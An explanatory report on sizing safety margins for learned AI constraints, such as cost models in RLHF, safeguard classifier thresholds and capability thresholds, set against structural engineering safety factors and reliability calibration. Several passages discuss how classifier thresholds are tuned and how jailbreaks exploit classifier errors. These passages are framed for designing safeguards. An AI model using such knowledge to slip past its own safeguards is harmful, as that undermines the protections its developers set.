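# How Large Should Safety Margins on Learned AI Constraints Be?

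## What is a safety margin on a learned constraint?

A safety margin is the distance a designer deliberately keeps between the state they expect a system to reach and the state at which it fails. Bridges, boilers and aircraft all have one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to need safety margins too, because many of the limits they set concern harm, and no instrument measures how much harm a chatbot's answer or a software agent's next action would do. They instead train a second model to estimate the harm, or use test results as a proxy for it. These estimates contain errors, so developers stop the system somewhat short of the limit. Structural engineers have worked for much longer on how large such a margin should be.

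### Load, resistance and a beam

Engineers describe the problem with two quantities. The load is the demand on a structure, the resistance is its capacity to withstand that demand, and the structure fails when load exceeds resistance. Take a floor beam that breaks under 30 tonnes, in a building where the designer expects at most 12. The safety factor is the ratio of the two, 30/12 = 2.5. The safety margin is the difference, 18 tonnes. (Aerospace engineers often express the margin as a share of the load instead, which here gives 1.5.)

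Neither 30 nor 12 tonnes is exact, because steel varies from batch to batch and a tenant may install a heavier machine than anyone planned for. The 18-tonne margin has to cover both. For a long time engineers provided this margin by dividing the material's strength by a fixed factor, a method called allowable stress design.

### The acceptance rule

A learned constraint is a requirement that developers check with a trained predictor or an empirical test instead of by measuring the harm directly. Often the predictor is a cost model, which takes an output or a planned action and returns a number for how harmful it is. Write C(x) for the true cost of an output x, Ĉ(x) for the predicted cost, L for the limit and m for the safety margin. The basic rule is then:

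accept x only if Ĉ(x) + m ≤ L

The predictor error is the true cost minus the predicted cost, so a positive error means the model underestimated the harm. An output that passes the check has a predicted cost of at most L − m, so its true cost can exceed the limit L only if the error is larger than the margin m. The failure probability, ε, is the chance that an output exceeds L despite passing the check, and it depends on how often the model underestimates the harm by more than m.

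In an invented example, costs start at 0 and the true limit is 10. Using a calibration set of 1,000 cases with known true costs, the developer estimates that the predictor's errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5. With a margin of 1, the developer accepts outputs with a predicted cost of up to 9. An output with a predicted cost of 8.8 and a true cost of 10.3 gets through because the predictor underestimated its cost by 1.5, or three standard deviations. The rule also blocks an output with a predicted cost of 9.4 and a true cost of 9.2, which would have done no unacceptable harm. A predicted cost of 9 is two standard deviations below the limit. Engineers call this kind of count the reliability index and use it to compare designs. How often an error exceeds 1 also depends on the shape of the error distribution, especially its upper tail.

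The rule uses a difference because a ratio would depend on where the cost scale starts, and many learned cost scores, unlike the load on a beam, have no natural zero. At the cut-off in the example, the safety factor is 10/9, about 1.11. Adding 100 to every cost lowers it to 110/109, about 1.01, although the outputs are the same and the margin is still 1.

### Limits in training

AI developers meet this problem in three places, and the first is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on the score from a separate cost model. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they ranked pairs of answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. The cost model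 learned from both the labels and the harmlessness rankings, so that harmful answers tend to score above the limit of 0 and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every answer to every prompt. That was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead required the expected cost plus a constant d to be at most 0. A positive d works as a safety margin on the average cost. The cost models from the three rounds of training put 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88% of test answers on the correct side of zero, so the last one was wrong on about one answer in seven. Training against them still cut the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that human labellers judged harmful, from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% for the final one.

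A limit on the average also allows individual answers to exceed it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In the invented example, nine outputs with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 20 average 6.5, which is under the limit of 10.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, made the margin explicit. During training, they required the mean predicted cost plus a margin, K times the standard deviation of the predicted costs, to stay at or below a limit τ. They then tested the trained model on held-out prompts and returned no model if the upper confidence bound on its cost was too high. In its simplest form, K is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. At 95% confidence, K is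 about 0.05 for 1,000 sampled answers and 0.005 for 100,000.

This margin covers the uncertainty that comes from sampling a finite number of answers. It does not cover predictor error, since the mean, the standard deviation and the final test all use the learned cost. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The zero point is also weakly grounded, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone. A ranking loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so it does not determine which score should count as the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still uses the basic formulation. It starts from the same limit on expected cost but makes the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

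In engineering terms, the load is the true harm in the model's outputs and the resistance is the limit on that harm. The comparison is loose for resistance, because a beam's strength is a physical property that engineers can study by breaking samples, whereas people choose the limit on harm. The chosen limit has no random variation, so the margin is needed almost entirely to cover uncertainty about the load.

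### Classifier thresholds

After training, developers can screen requests and answers with a classifier that blocks whatever scores above a threshold. That threshold is L − m in the acceptance rule, and a developer can set it without stating the limit L and the margin m separately.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic set such thresholds. They calibrated a classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. For a two-stage design that uses less compute, they instead set the first classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of their known attack examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier. A later version of the system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

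A refusal rate sets the share of conversations that the margin blocks, but developers must estimate the failure probability separately by having people attack the system. The refusal rate may also change on new traffic, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) warns about thresholds that developers tune on a validation set.

The load is now the harmfulness of an exchange, and the resistance is the level of harm the developer will tolerate. Some users, unlike wind on a building, deliberately search for weaknesses, in this case prompts on which the classifier errs. The errors that matter are therefore not a random sample of those in ordinary traffic.

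### Capability thresholds

The third use concerns a whole model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed, and tests serve as the predictor of whether a model has reached it. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

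When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it reported substantial uncertainty about whether its models had passed certain thresholds. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This precaution is a safety margin because the developer treats a model as over the threshold once tests can no longer show that it is clearly below.

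Here the load is the model's dangerous ability and the resistance is what the existing safeguards can withstand, which is closer to the engineer's meaning than a chosen limit on cost. The two have no common unit, so a score on a biology test, for example, can't be subtracted from the strength of a set of safeguards the way tonnes can be subtracted from tonnes. The errors also may not average zero, although they do in the invented example. A test may draw out less than the model can do, which is called the elicitation gap, or it may be easier than the real task and overstate the danger.

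### What a wide margin costs and a narrow one risks

A wide margin blocks harmless outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for setting classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model launch. At release in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The margin covered nearly all of biology, so the safeguards could reroute a user's question about a lab result to a less capable model.

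A developer can sometimes delay release to get a narrower margin, or release sooner with a wider one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have held back general access by weeks or months. The company released the model with the broad classifier, then rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained it. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, its term for the reroutings. In the invented example, retraining that halved σ to 0.25 would let the developer cut the margin from 1 to 0.5 and keep the cut-off two standard deviations from the limit, provided the errors kept the same shape. Outputs with predicted costs between 9 and 9.5 would become available. The 85% figure measures that kind of gain, not how many harmful requests get past the new classifier.

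Better classifiers do not always lead to a narrower margin. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, even though its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the current version, still depends on its safeguards for general release.

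With a narrow margin, smaller errors lead to harm. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so a single missed request might matter more than thousands of needless refusals. The company also expects the margin to absorb minor jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier would then unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. By Anthropic's own judgment, the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor. Anthropic illustrates the margin with a diagram but doesn't give its width, so it is unclear how large an error the margin could absorb.

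In *Safety Factors*, the philosopher Hansson describes the same choice in engineering generally as a balance between the danger of too little reserve capacity and the cost of unused reserve.

### Safety reserves in machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) first proposed applying "safety reserves" to machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) developed the idea later that year. Safety reserves include safety factors, which are multiplicative, and safety margins, which are additive. Keeping a reserve is one of four strategies the papers borrow from engineering: the others are removing the hazard, failing safely, and adding procedures such as audits.

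Their definition starts from a distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but its probability distribution is known. Under uncertainty, the distribution is also unknown, at least in part. Ordinary machine learning minimises average loss on training data and assumes that later cases will come from the same distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh let θ stand for what the developer does not know, such as how the cases in use differ from those in training. Let R(h, θ) be the average loss of a model h if θ holds, and R₀(θ) the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. A safety reserve then limits one of two quantities:

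- the largest value, over all θ, of the ratio R(h, θ) / R₀(θ)
- the largest value, over all θ, of the difference R(h, θ) − R₀(θ)

A limit on the ratio and a limit on the difference can favour different models. Suppose a diagnostic model may go to either of two hospitals, where the best achievable error rates are 2% and 10% (these figures are again invented). Model A would err in 4% of cases at the first hospital and 12% at the second, while Model B would err in 2.5% and 15%. Model A's worst ratio is 2 and Model B's is 1.5, so a limit on the ratio favours B. Model A's worst difference is 2 percentage points and Model B's is 5, so a limit on the difference favours A.

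This reserve differs from m in the acceptance rule. The reserve limits how far a model falls short of the best achievable one, which at the second hospital is still wrong in one case out of ten. The acceptance rule measures each output's distance from a fixed limit on harm. The maximum over θ, which sizes the reserve for the worst distribution the developer considers possible, does carry over to the acceptance rule. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) had already defended safety factors in engineering on similar grounds, as indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

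A developer choosing m for a learned constraint faces three difficulties. First, the failure distribution is unknown, because a calibration set of 1,000 cases contains few or none of the rare, large underestimates that cause failures. Second, the margin depends on a learned predictor, whose errors can change when the inputs change or when developers train a system to score well on that predictor. Third, capability grows between calibrations, so a margin measured on one model may be too small for the next.

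## How did engineers choose safety factors before they could estimate failure rates?

Structural engineers also long worked without knowing the failure distribution. They chose safety factors by judgment, wrote them into building codes and revised them as they saw which structures failed.

### Allowable stress design

Until the 1960s, most codes used allowable stress design. The designer starts from the loads expected in ordinary use and calculates the stress, or force per unit of area, that they cause in each part of the structure. The calculation assumes elastic behaviour, in which stress rises in proportion to load and the part springs back afterwards. The designer then compares the result with the stress at which the part would yield (deform permanently), break or buckle:

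calculated stress ≤ limiting stress / safety factor

In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood gives the example of a rule that keeps stress below 60% of the yield stress. The safety factor is then 1/0.6, or 5/3. Suppose a steel yields at 250 megapascals (MPa), so the rule allows 150 MPa. A floor beam spanning 6 metres and carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre has a maximum bending moment of 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kilonewton-metres. Stress equals this moment divided by the section modulus, which measures how well the beam's cross-section resists bending. The designer therefore needs a section modulus of at least 600 cubic centimetres. The load could then rise by two-thirds before the calculated stress reached yield.

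The beam can carry more than 5/3 of the expected load before it collapses, because its outer edges yield first and the rest of the cross-section can still take more, which the elastic calculation ignores. British designers usually applied a factor of four, and Andrews (1924), in *The Strength of Steel Frame Buildings*, corrected the similar belief, held by many people, that a building would collapse at four times its ordinary load. Andrews found it very hard to say what multiple would cause collapse. Failures could have shown it, but Andrews could not remember seeing details of a single one in the previous twenty years.

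Ellingwood writes that "no one knew" the risk of failure at a factor of 5/3. The factor compares one load with one strength, but the risk also depends on how much each varies. Suppose two structures both have an average strength of 100 and an average load of 60, which gives both a safety factor of 5/3, and that strength and load vary independently and follow normal distributions. In the first structure, strength and load both have a standard deviation of 5. The average gap of 40 between them is then 5.7 times the gap's own standard deviation, and the chance of failure is below one in 100 million. In the second, the standard deviations are 10 for strength and 15 for load, so the average gap is only 2.2 times its standard deviation and the chance of failure is about one in 75.

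Engineers knew that loads and strengths varied. Galambos explained in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that the traditional method assumes both have distributions but treats those distributions as unknown. The designer specifies a high load and a low strength and relies on the ratio between them to cover the remaining uncertainty.

### Where the numbers came from

Randall (1973), in *Historical Notes on Structural Safety*, attributes the factor of safety to "a wealth of experiences" and cites outstanding structures, advances in engineering and safety regulations. Galambos names past successes, past failures and research on how structures behave. Engineers could also look up factors in reference books such as Lobben's *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, which gives steel a factor of 5 under a steady load and 15 in machinery exposed to hard use, and brickwork factors from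 15 to 40. Lobben offered the table only as a guide. Its factors rise as loads become more variable, but a designer could not determine the remaining risk from them.

Committees turned such habits into rules. Britain set up a Steel Structures Research Committee in 1929 because engineers felt that the existing rules were too conservative. According to Brown's *More from the history of steel design code development*, the committee based its first report on current practice, without new research, and that report went into the national steel standard, BS 449. The committee then tested real buildings. The engineer J. F. Baker wrote that the tests showed the design method to be "almost entirely irrational". In 1936 the committee proposed new rules, but the 1948 revision of the standard did not include them. Baker thought the proposed rules had failed because they were complex and did not reliably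 save material.

Over the past century safety factors have generally fallen, as Ellingwood notes. In 1977 Galambos, in *History of Steel Beam Design*, gave these figures for American steel beams, with the factor measured against yield:

| Year | Allowed stress as a share of yield stress | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1918 | 58% | 1.72 |
| 1923 | 54.5% | 1.83 |
| 1936 | 60.6% | 1.65 |
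| 1963 | 60% | 1.67 |

The 1923 figure comes from the first specification of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC). After 13 years of use, the institute decided that 1.83 was too high and raised the allowed stress from 18,000 to 20,000 pounds per square inch. The factor hardly changed over the next four decades, but beams kept getting lighter. Galambos designed the same two-span beam under the 1923 and 1976 rules and found that the later design needed about half the steel. Lowering the factor from 1.83 to 1.67 reduces the required strength by only 9%. Much of the saving came from a wider choice of steel sections, better formulas for buckling and permission to count on strength beyond first yield. The older, cruder calculations had left unintended extra strength in the beam, and this reserve shrank as engineers refined the calculations.

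Some reductions in safety factors went further than later engineers would accept. In *Steel design since 1932*, Brown compared successive editions of BS 449 and found that the maximum allowed bending stress rose from 8 tons per square inch in 1932 to 10 in 1948. The 1932 rule for beams that can buckle sideways already looks optimistic by modern standards, and the 1948 rule allowed even more stress. Later editions returned to the 1932 rule in 1969 and tightened it further in 1989.

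A long run without failures is weak evidence for lowering a safety factor. It suggests that the factor was large enough, but doesn't show how much of it the structures needed. In *A history of the safety factors* (2011), Beal asks how much of the practice was science and how much was "black art". Beal observes that engineers calculate stresses to 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

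Aircraft designers have a stronger reason to keep margins small, because every extra kilogram reduces performance. American rules require an aircraft structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, which is roughly the highest load designers expect in service. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traces this number through US military practice.

In the 1920s, aircraft designers specified only the ultimate load, which the structure had to withstand without breaking. They assumed it was about twice the load the aircraft would meet in flight. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply from a fast run and reached 7.8 g (7.8 times the normal force of gravity) in a fighter designed for 8.5 g. The design load was therefore 1.09 times the load in that manoeuvre. The Army's Air Corps later raised the design load for fighters to 12 g.

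Around 1930, test flights produced loads on a fighter's tail that were two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed that the safety factor should be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report used the same measurements but assumed a factor of 1.5, and concluded that aircraft were already flying with that factor. Muller and Schmid judged that neither value had statistical support. But pilots were already flying at two-thirds of the ultimate load without damaging their aircraft, and opinion moved towards 1.5. The Air Corps applied that factor to tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934. It also decided against designing for the highest recorded accelerations, which would have required an ultimate load of 15.75 g, because it did not think the extra weight was justified.

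Some later writers trace the safety factor of 1.5 to a new aluminium alloy whose breaking stress was about 1.5 times its yield stress. Muller and Schmid reject this because the tail rule came first and the alloy then in use had a ratio of 1.7. The engineer A. Epstein, who drafted the Air Corps specification, called the factor "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

Other countries used different factors. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) reports that Germany's factor moved between 1.8 and 2.0 and that Britain kept 2.0 until 1936. Ebner takes these differences as a sign of how uncertain the values were. The rules also assumed different loads, so a higher factor did not always mean a stronger aircraft. For very large aircraft, the American rules multiplied a limit load of 2.5 g by 1.5 to get 3.75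 g, while the German rules multiplied 2.0 g by 1.8 to get 3.6 g.

Engineers also disagree about what the factor is for. Ebner says it covers errors in the assumed loads, in the stress calculation, in material properties and in the dimensions of parts. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three NASA engineers, say it covers loads above the limit, the bending these cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They exclude mistakes in analysis, poor design and variation in materials. If the people who estimate loads, calculate stresses and make the parts all rely on the same 50% margin, it may be too small when their errors coincide. A single margin on a learned constraint may be too small for the same reason if developers expect it to absorb predictor error, new kinds of input and deliberate attacks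 together.

### When judgment works

Ellingwood considers judgment good enough for setting safety factors while a technology changes little or only gradually, and while the people who write standards have time to learn from experience. This is because a factor chosen by judgment rests on the record of past structures, which is a good guide only if the next structure resembles them. AI developers often lack the time to build such a record, as Anthropic found with its slow laboratory studies of biological risk.

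### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The best-known case of a design that went beyond engineers' experience is the suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, which collapsed in November 1940, a few months after it opened. The wind that morning reached about 42 miles per hour. The deck was rising and falling in waves when a band holding one of the main cables slipped at mid-span. The deck then began to twist, tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. Most engineers now attribute the collapse to torsional flutter, in which the twisting changed the airflow in a way that caused more twisting, until the deck tore apart.

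Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941; conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022), found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. It failed because of oscillations, and they warned that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

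A larger factor on static stress would therefore have addressed the wrong problem, though it might still have helped by accident, since more steel usually makes a deck heavier and stiffer. The engineer Clark Eldridge had first proposed a truss 25 feet deep for the bridge, but the final design used plate girders 8 feet deep. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, leading engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing.

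The bridge's proportions were far outside earlier practice. Its main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. This fits Ellingwood's condition, but rapid change is only part of the explanation. Wind had already destroyed light, flexible suspension bridges in the 19th century, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to resist it. The last major suspension bridge failure had been in 1889, and four months after the Tacoma collapse the engineering professor J. K. Finch wrote that the earlier difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The deck had also moved visibly since its construction, but STRUCTURE magazine notes that nobody took this to mean the bridge was unsafe.

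### Sibly and Walker's bridge failures

Sibly and Walker argued in 1977 that Tacoma belonged to a wider pattern. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, summarises their study, which examined 143 structural accidents and singled out a series of bridge failures:

- The Dee Bridge (1847) had cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties. Engineers thought the ties added reserve strength, but they put extra compression and bending into the beams, which buckled sideways.
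- The Tay Bridge (1879) fell partly because its design did not allow enough for wind.
- The Quebec Bridge (1907) collapsed during construction when members in compression buckled.
- The Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940) failed through wind-driven oscillation.
- Several steel box-girder bridges failed around 1970, when imperfect shapes and stresses left by welding made their plates buckle.

Sibly and Walker concluded that in each case the designers had provided the strength that accepted methods required. They attributed the failures to the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that had been too small to matter in early bridges of a given type became decisive as spans grew. By then designers had forgotten the assumptions and limits of their methods.

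The technical causes fit this account well, but the study is weaker evidence of how often success leads to failure, because of how its cases were chosen. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote often about failure, said in *American Scientist* that Sibly's research was mainly about failures caused by extending existing designs to new situations. Extrapolation is therefore expected in those cases, and they do not show how many bridge types engineers extended without a collapse. Petroski's *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports that each failure came at a time of longer spans, more slender designs, more confidence in analysis or falling safety factors. Many periods of successful bridge building would also meet at least one of those four conditions.

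The roughly 30-year interval between failures is the best-known part of the pattern but the least secure. The gaps were 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years, and Sibly and Walker offered this regularity more as a point for discussion than as a serious finding. One suggested reason for it is that 30 years is long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the previous one's knowledge. The box girders fit that explanation poorly, because they were a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, as Firth explains in *Learning from history*. Two of them collapsed during construction in 1970, killing four people in Wales and 35 in Melbourne. These collapses are better evidence for Ellingwood's condition than for a cycle of forgetting.

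The cycle's predictions have also been poor. Petroski (AISC, 2006) noted that it implied another major failure around 2000. The leading candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck, but none collapsed. Petroski instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed under pedestrians in 1999 and 2000 but did not collapse. After a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski suggested in Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse kind of* that it "might still be in the range", but later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates. A prediction that can be matched to such different events is hard to test. In *Comment and Reply* (Hayward and Brady, 2013), Hayward also questions whether the cycle is valid.

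### The case for a fixed factor

These failures don't show that fixed factors were a poor tool for ordinary structures. A designer can apply one without statistical training, and an inspector can check the result with a single division. Baker's committee had a better theory of how steel frames behave, but simpler rules prevailed. Brown concludes that the methods of 1948 have proved safe, if conservative. Zipay and colleagues add that one fixed factor sets the same requirement for every aircraft, so engineers can verify each aircraft's strength consistently.

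A fixed factor can also cover errors that nobody has measured. In 1972 Galambos considered fully probabilistic design an unattainable ideal because engineers could not adequately quantify flaws in fabrication and construction, and so still needed factors based on judgment. An aircraft's reserve strength also has to cover events that its designers did not plan for. In 1979 a Boeing 727 rolled over and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The badly damaged plane landed, and all 89 people on board survived.

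The same factor still leaves some structures much closer to failure than others, as in the two with a factor of 5/3. Ellingwood argues that by the late 20th century trial and error had also become hard to defend, because construction methods were changing quickly and the public expected more. In 1980, Ellingwood and three colleagues published a probabilistic basis for American codes as NBS Special Publication 577. They kept the simple format, and designers still multiply loads and strengths by fixed numbers.

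## How are load and resistance factors calibrated to a target reliability?

An engineer can also choose an acceptable probability of failure first and then work back to the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued for this approach in the early 1960s. Load and strength both vary, so their ratio has a distribution, and a single safety factor marks only one point on it, such as the mean or median. The paper concluded that the probability of failure should replace the conventional factor. Engineers instead kept the factors and used probability to set them, which they call code calibration.

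### The reliability index

Let Q be the load on part of a structure and R its resistance, both now random variables. The part fails if R − Q is below zero. Suppose Q and R are independent and follow normal distributions with means μQ and μR and standard deviations σQ and σR. The difference R − Q is then also normal, with a mean of μR − μQ and a variance of σR² + σQ². The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero:

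β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²)

The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Some values are:

| β | Failure probability | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 1.75 | 4.0% | 25 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 4,300 |
| 4.5 | 0.00034% | 290,000 |

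The two structures with a safety factor of 5/3 in the previous section had β values of 5.7 and 2.2. The formula also applies to the acceptance rule for a learned constraint. The limit L is fixed, so σR is zero. For an output at the cut-off, β is then the margin divided by the standard deviation of the predictor error. With a margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, β is 2. If the errors were normal, about 1 in 44 such outputs would exceed the limit.

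To find a safety factor, the designer runs the formula backwards. Take a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a resistance whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean, and a target β of 3. The unknown is the mean resistance:

(μR − 100) / √((0.1μR)² + 20²) = 3

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives 0.91μR² − 200μR + 6,400 = 0. The solution above 100 is about 181, so the part needs an average strength about 1.81 times the average load.

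That factor gives the target β only for these spreads. If the load's standard deviation were 10, a factor of 1.55 would be enough, and if it were 30, the factor would have to be 2.10. If a code fixed the factor at 1.81, the failure probability would be about one in 22,000 in the first case and one in 96 in the second.

The required factor also depends on the shape of the distributions. Engineers often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normal. The variable then never falls below zero, and large values are more common than under a normal distribution. If load and resistance were both lognormal with the same means and standard deviations as in the example, a factor of 1.81 would give a failure probability of about 0.3% instead of 0.13%. Reaching 0.13% would take a factor of about 1.92.

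### First-order reliability methods

Most real checks involve more than two variables, which may multiply each other and may not be normally distributed. First-order reliability methods extend β to these cases. The engineer defines a function g of all the variables that is negative when the part fails, then approximates g by a linear function near a chosen point.

Early methods calculated the reliability index, β, at the point where every variable is at its mean, so the result could depend on how the failure condition was written. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, which the National Bureau of Standards published in 1980 as Special Publication 577 (SP 577), illustrates this problem with a steel beam under a fixed bending moment. The beam's strength is its yield stress multiplied by its section modulus. An engineer can check that this strength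 exceeds the moment, or that the yield stress exceeds the moment divided by the section modulus. The two checks are equivalent, but the first gives a β of 3.97 and the second 4.28, which correspond to failure probabilities of about one in 28,000 and one in 107,000.

The later method removes this discrepancy. The engineer rescales every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and defines β as the shortest distance from the origin to the surface where g = 0. The surface is the same however the engineer writes the check, so β is too. The point on the surface nearest the origin is called the design point, and it is roughly the most likely combination of values at which the part fails. If a variable is not normally distributed, the engineer substitutes a normal distribution with the same density and cumulative probability at the design point. This substitution changes as the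 design point moves, so a computer repeats the calculation until β settles, usually within five rounds.

For the steel beam, this method gives a β of 5.14. Most of the increase comes from treating the yield stress as lognormal, which makes very low values less likely. With a normal yield stress of the same mean and spread, β is about 4.26. The lognormal assumption lowers the failure probability from about one in 100,000 to one in 7 million, and engineers rarely have enough data on extremely weak steel to test it.

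### Separate factors for separate uncertainties

The design point also gives a way to divide one safety factor into several. For two normal variables, Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, give its coordinates as:

Q* = μQ + βσQ² / √(σR² + σQ²)

R* = μR − βσR² / √(σR² + σQ²)

In the worked example, load and resistance are both about 144.5 at the point of failure, where they are equal. The load factor is 144.5/100, or about 1.44, and the resistance factor is 144.5/181, or about 0.80. Dividing the load factor by the resistance factor gives back 1.81, apart from rounding. A more variable load would have a larger load factor.

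With several loads, the rule becomes:

φRₙ ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Rₙ is the nominal strength, which the designer calculates from standard formulas, and φ is the resistance factor, normally below 1. Each Q is now the nominal value of one kind of load, and each γ is its load factor, normally above 1. Engineers call this format load and resistance factor design, or LRFD. The designer only has to multiply and add, without calculating any probabilities.

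Allowable stress design uses a single safety factor, which treats all loads as equally uncertain. The National Bureau of Standards report compares two roofs designed for the same snow load and the same allowable stresses, one much heavier than the other. The heavier roof is less likely to fail because more of its total load is its own weight, which engineers can predict far more accurately than the next fifty years of snow.

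A single safety factor can also fail badly when two loads oppose each other. The report describes a tall structure whose own weight compresses one side by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the design wind pulls on that side with 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi against a tensile strength of 200 psi, which looks like a safety factor of 2. But a wind load only 20% higher, 600 psi, would raise the net tension to the full 200 psi strength. According to the report, engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England. SP 577's rule for opposing loads would catch the problem by applying a separate factor to each load. It multiplies the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3, giving a net tension of 290 psi, so the design fails the check.

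### The four steps of SP 577

By the late 1970s, several American groups were moving towards this kind of design, each for its own material. Ellingwood recalls in the NIST retrospective that the groups might have written incompatible load rules, even though most buildings combine materials. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell worked at the bureau on one set of load factors for all the materials.

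They started by estimating the β that existing codes already implied. This required the mean and spread of every load and strength. For a steel beam they combined three sources of variation:

- The strength in tests averaged 1.02 times the strength that the formula predicted, with a spread of 6%.
- The actual yield stress averaged 1.05 times the specified one, with a spread of 10%.
- The actual section modulus averaged 1.00 times the nominal one, with a spread of 5%.

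Multiplying the averages gives a mean strength of 1.07 times the nominal value. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 13% here. The dead load (the weight of the structure and anything permanently fixed to it) had a spread of 10%. The largest live load in 50 years, from people and movable contents, had a spread of 25%, the largest wind load 37%, and the largest earthquake load more than 100%. The team often relied on professional judgment where it had no data on an uncertainty, such as errors in the load model.

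Next they observed how β varied across materials and loads. Typical values under the codes of the time were:

| Member | Loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Dead + live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Dead + snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, bending | Dead + live | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam, shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead + live | 2.0 |
| Laminated timber beam | Dead + live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | Dead + live | 7.4 |
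| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | Dead + live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, Boston | Dead + live + earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead + live + earthquake | 1.5 |

Taken literally, a β of 2.0 means one failure in 44 and a β of 7.4 means fewer than one in a trillion. Each committee had set its factors from experience with its own material, and none had intended such a range.

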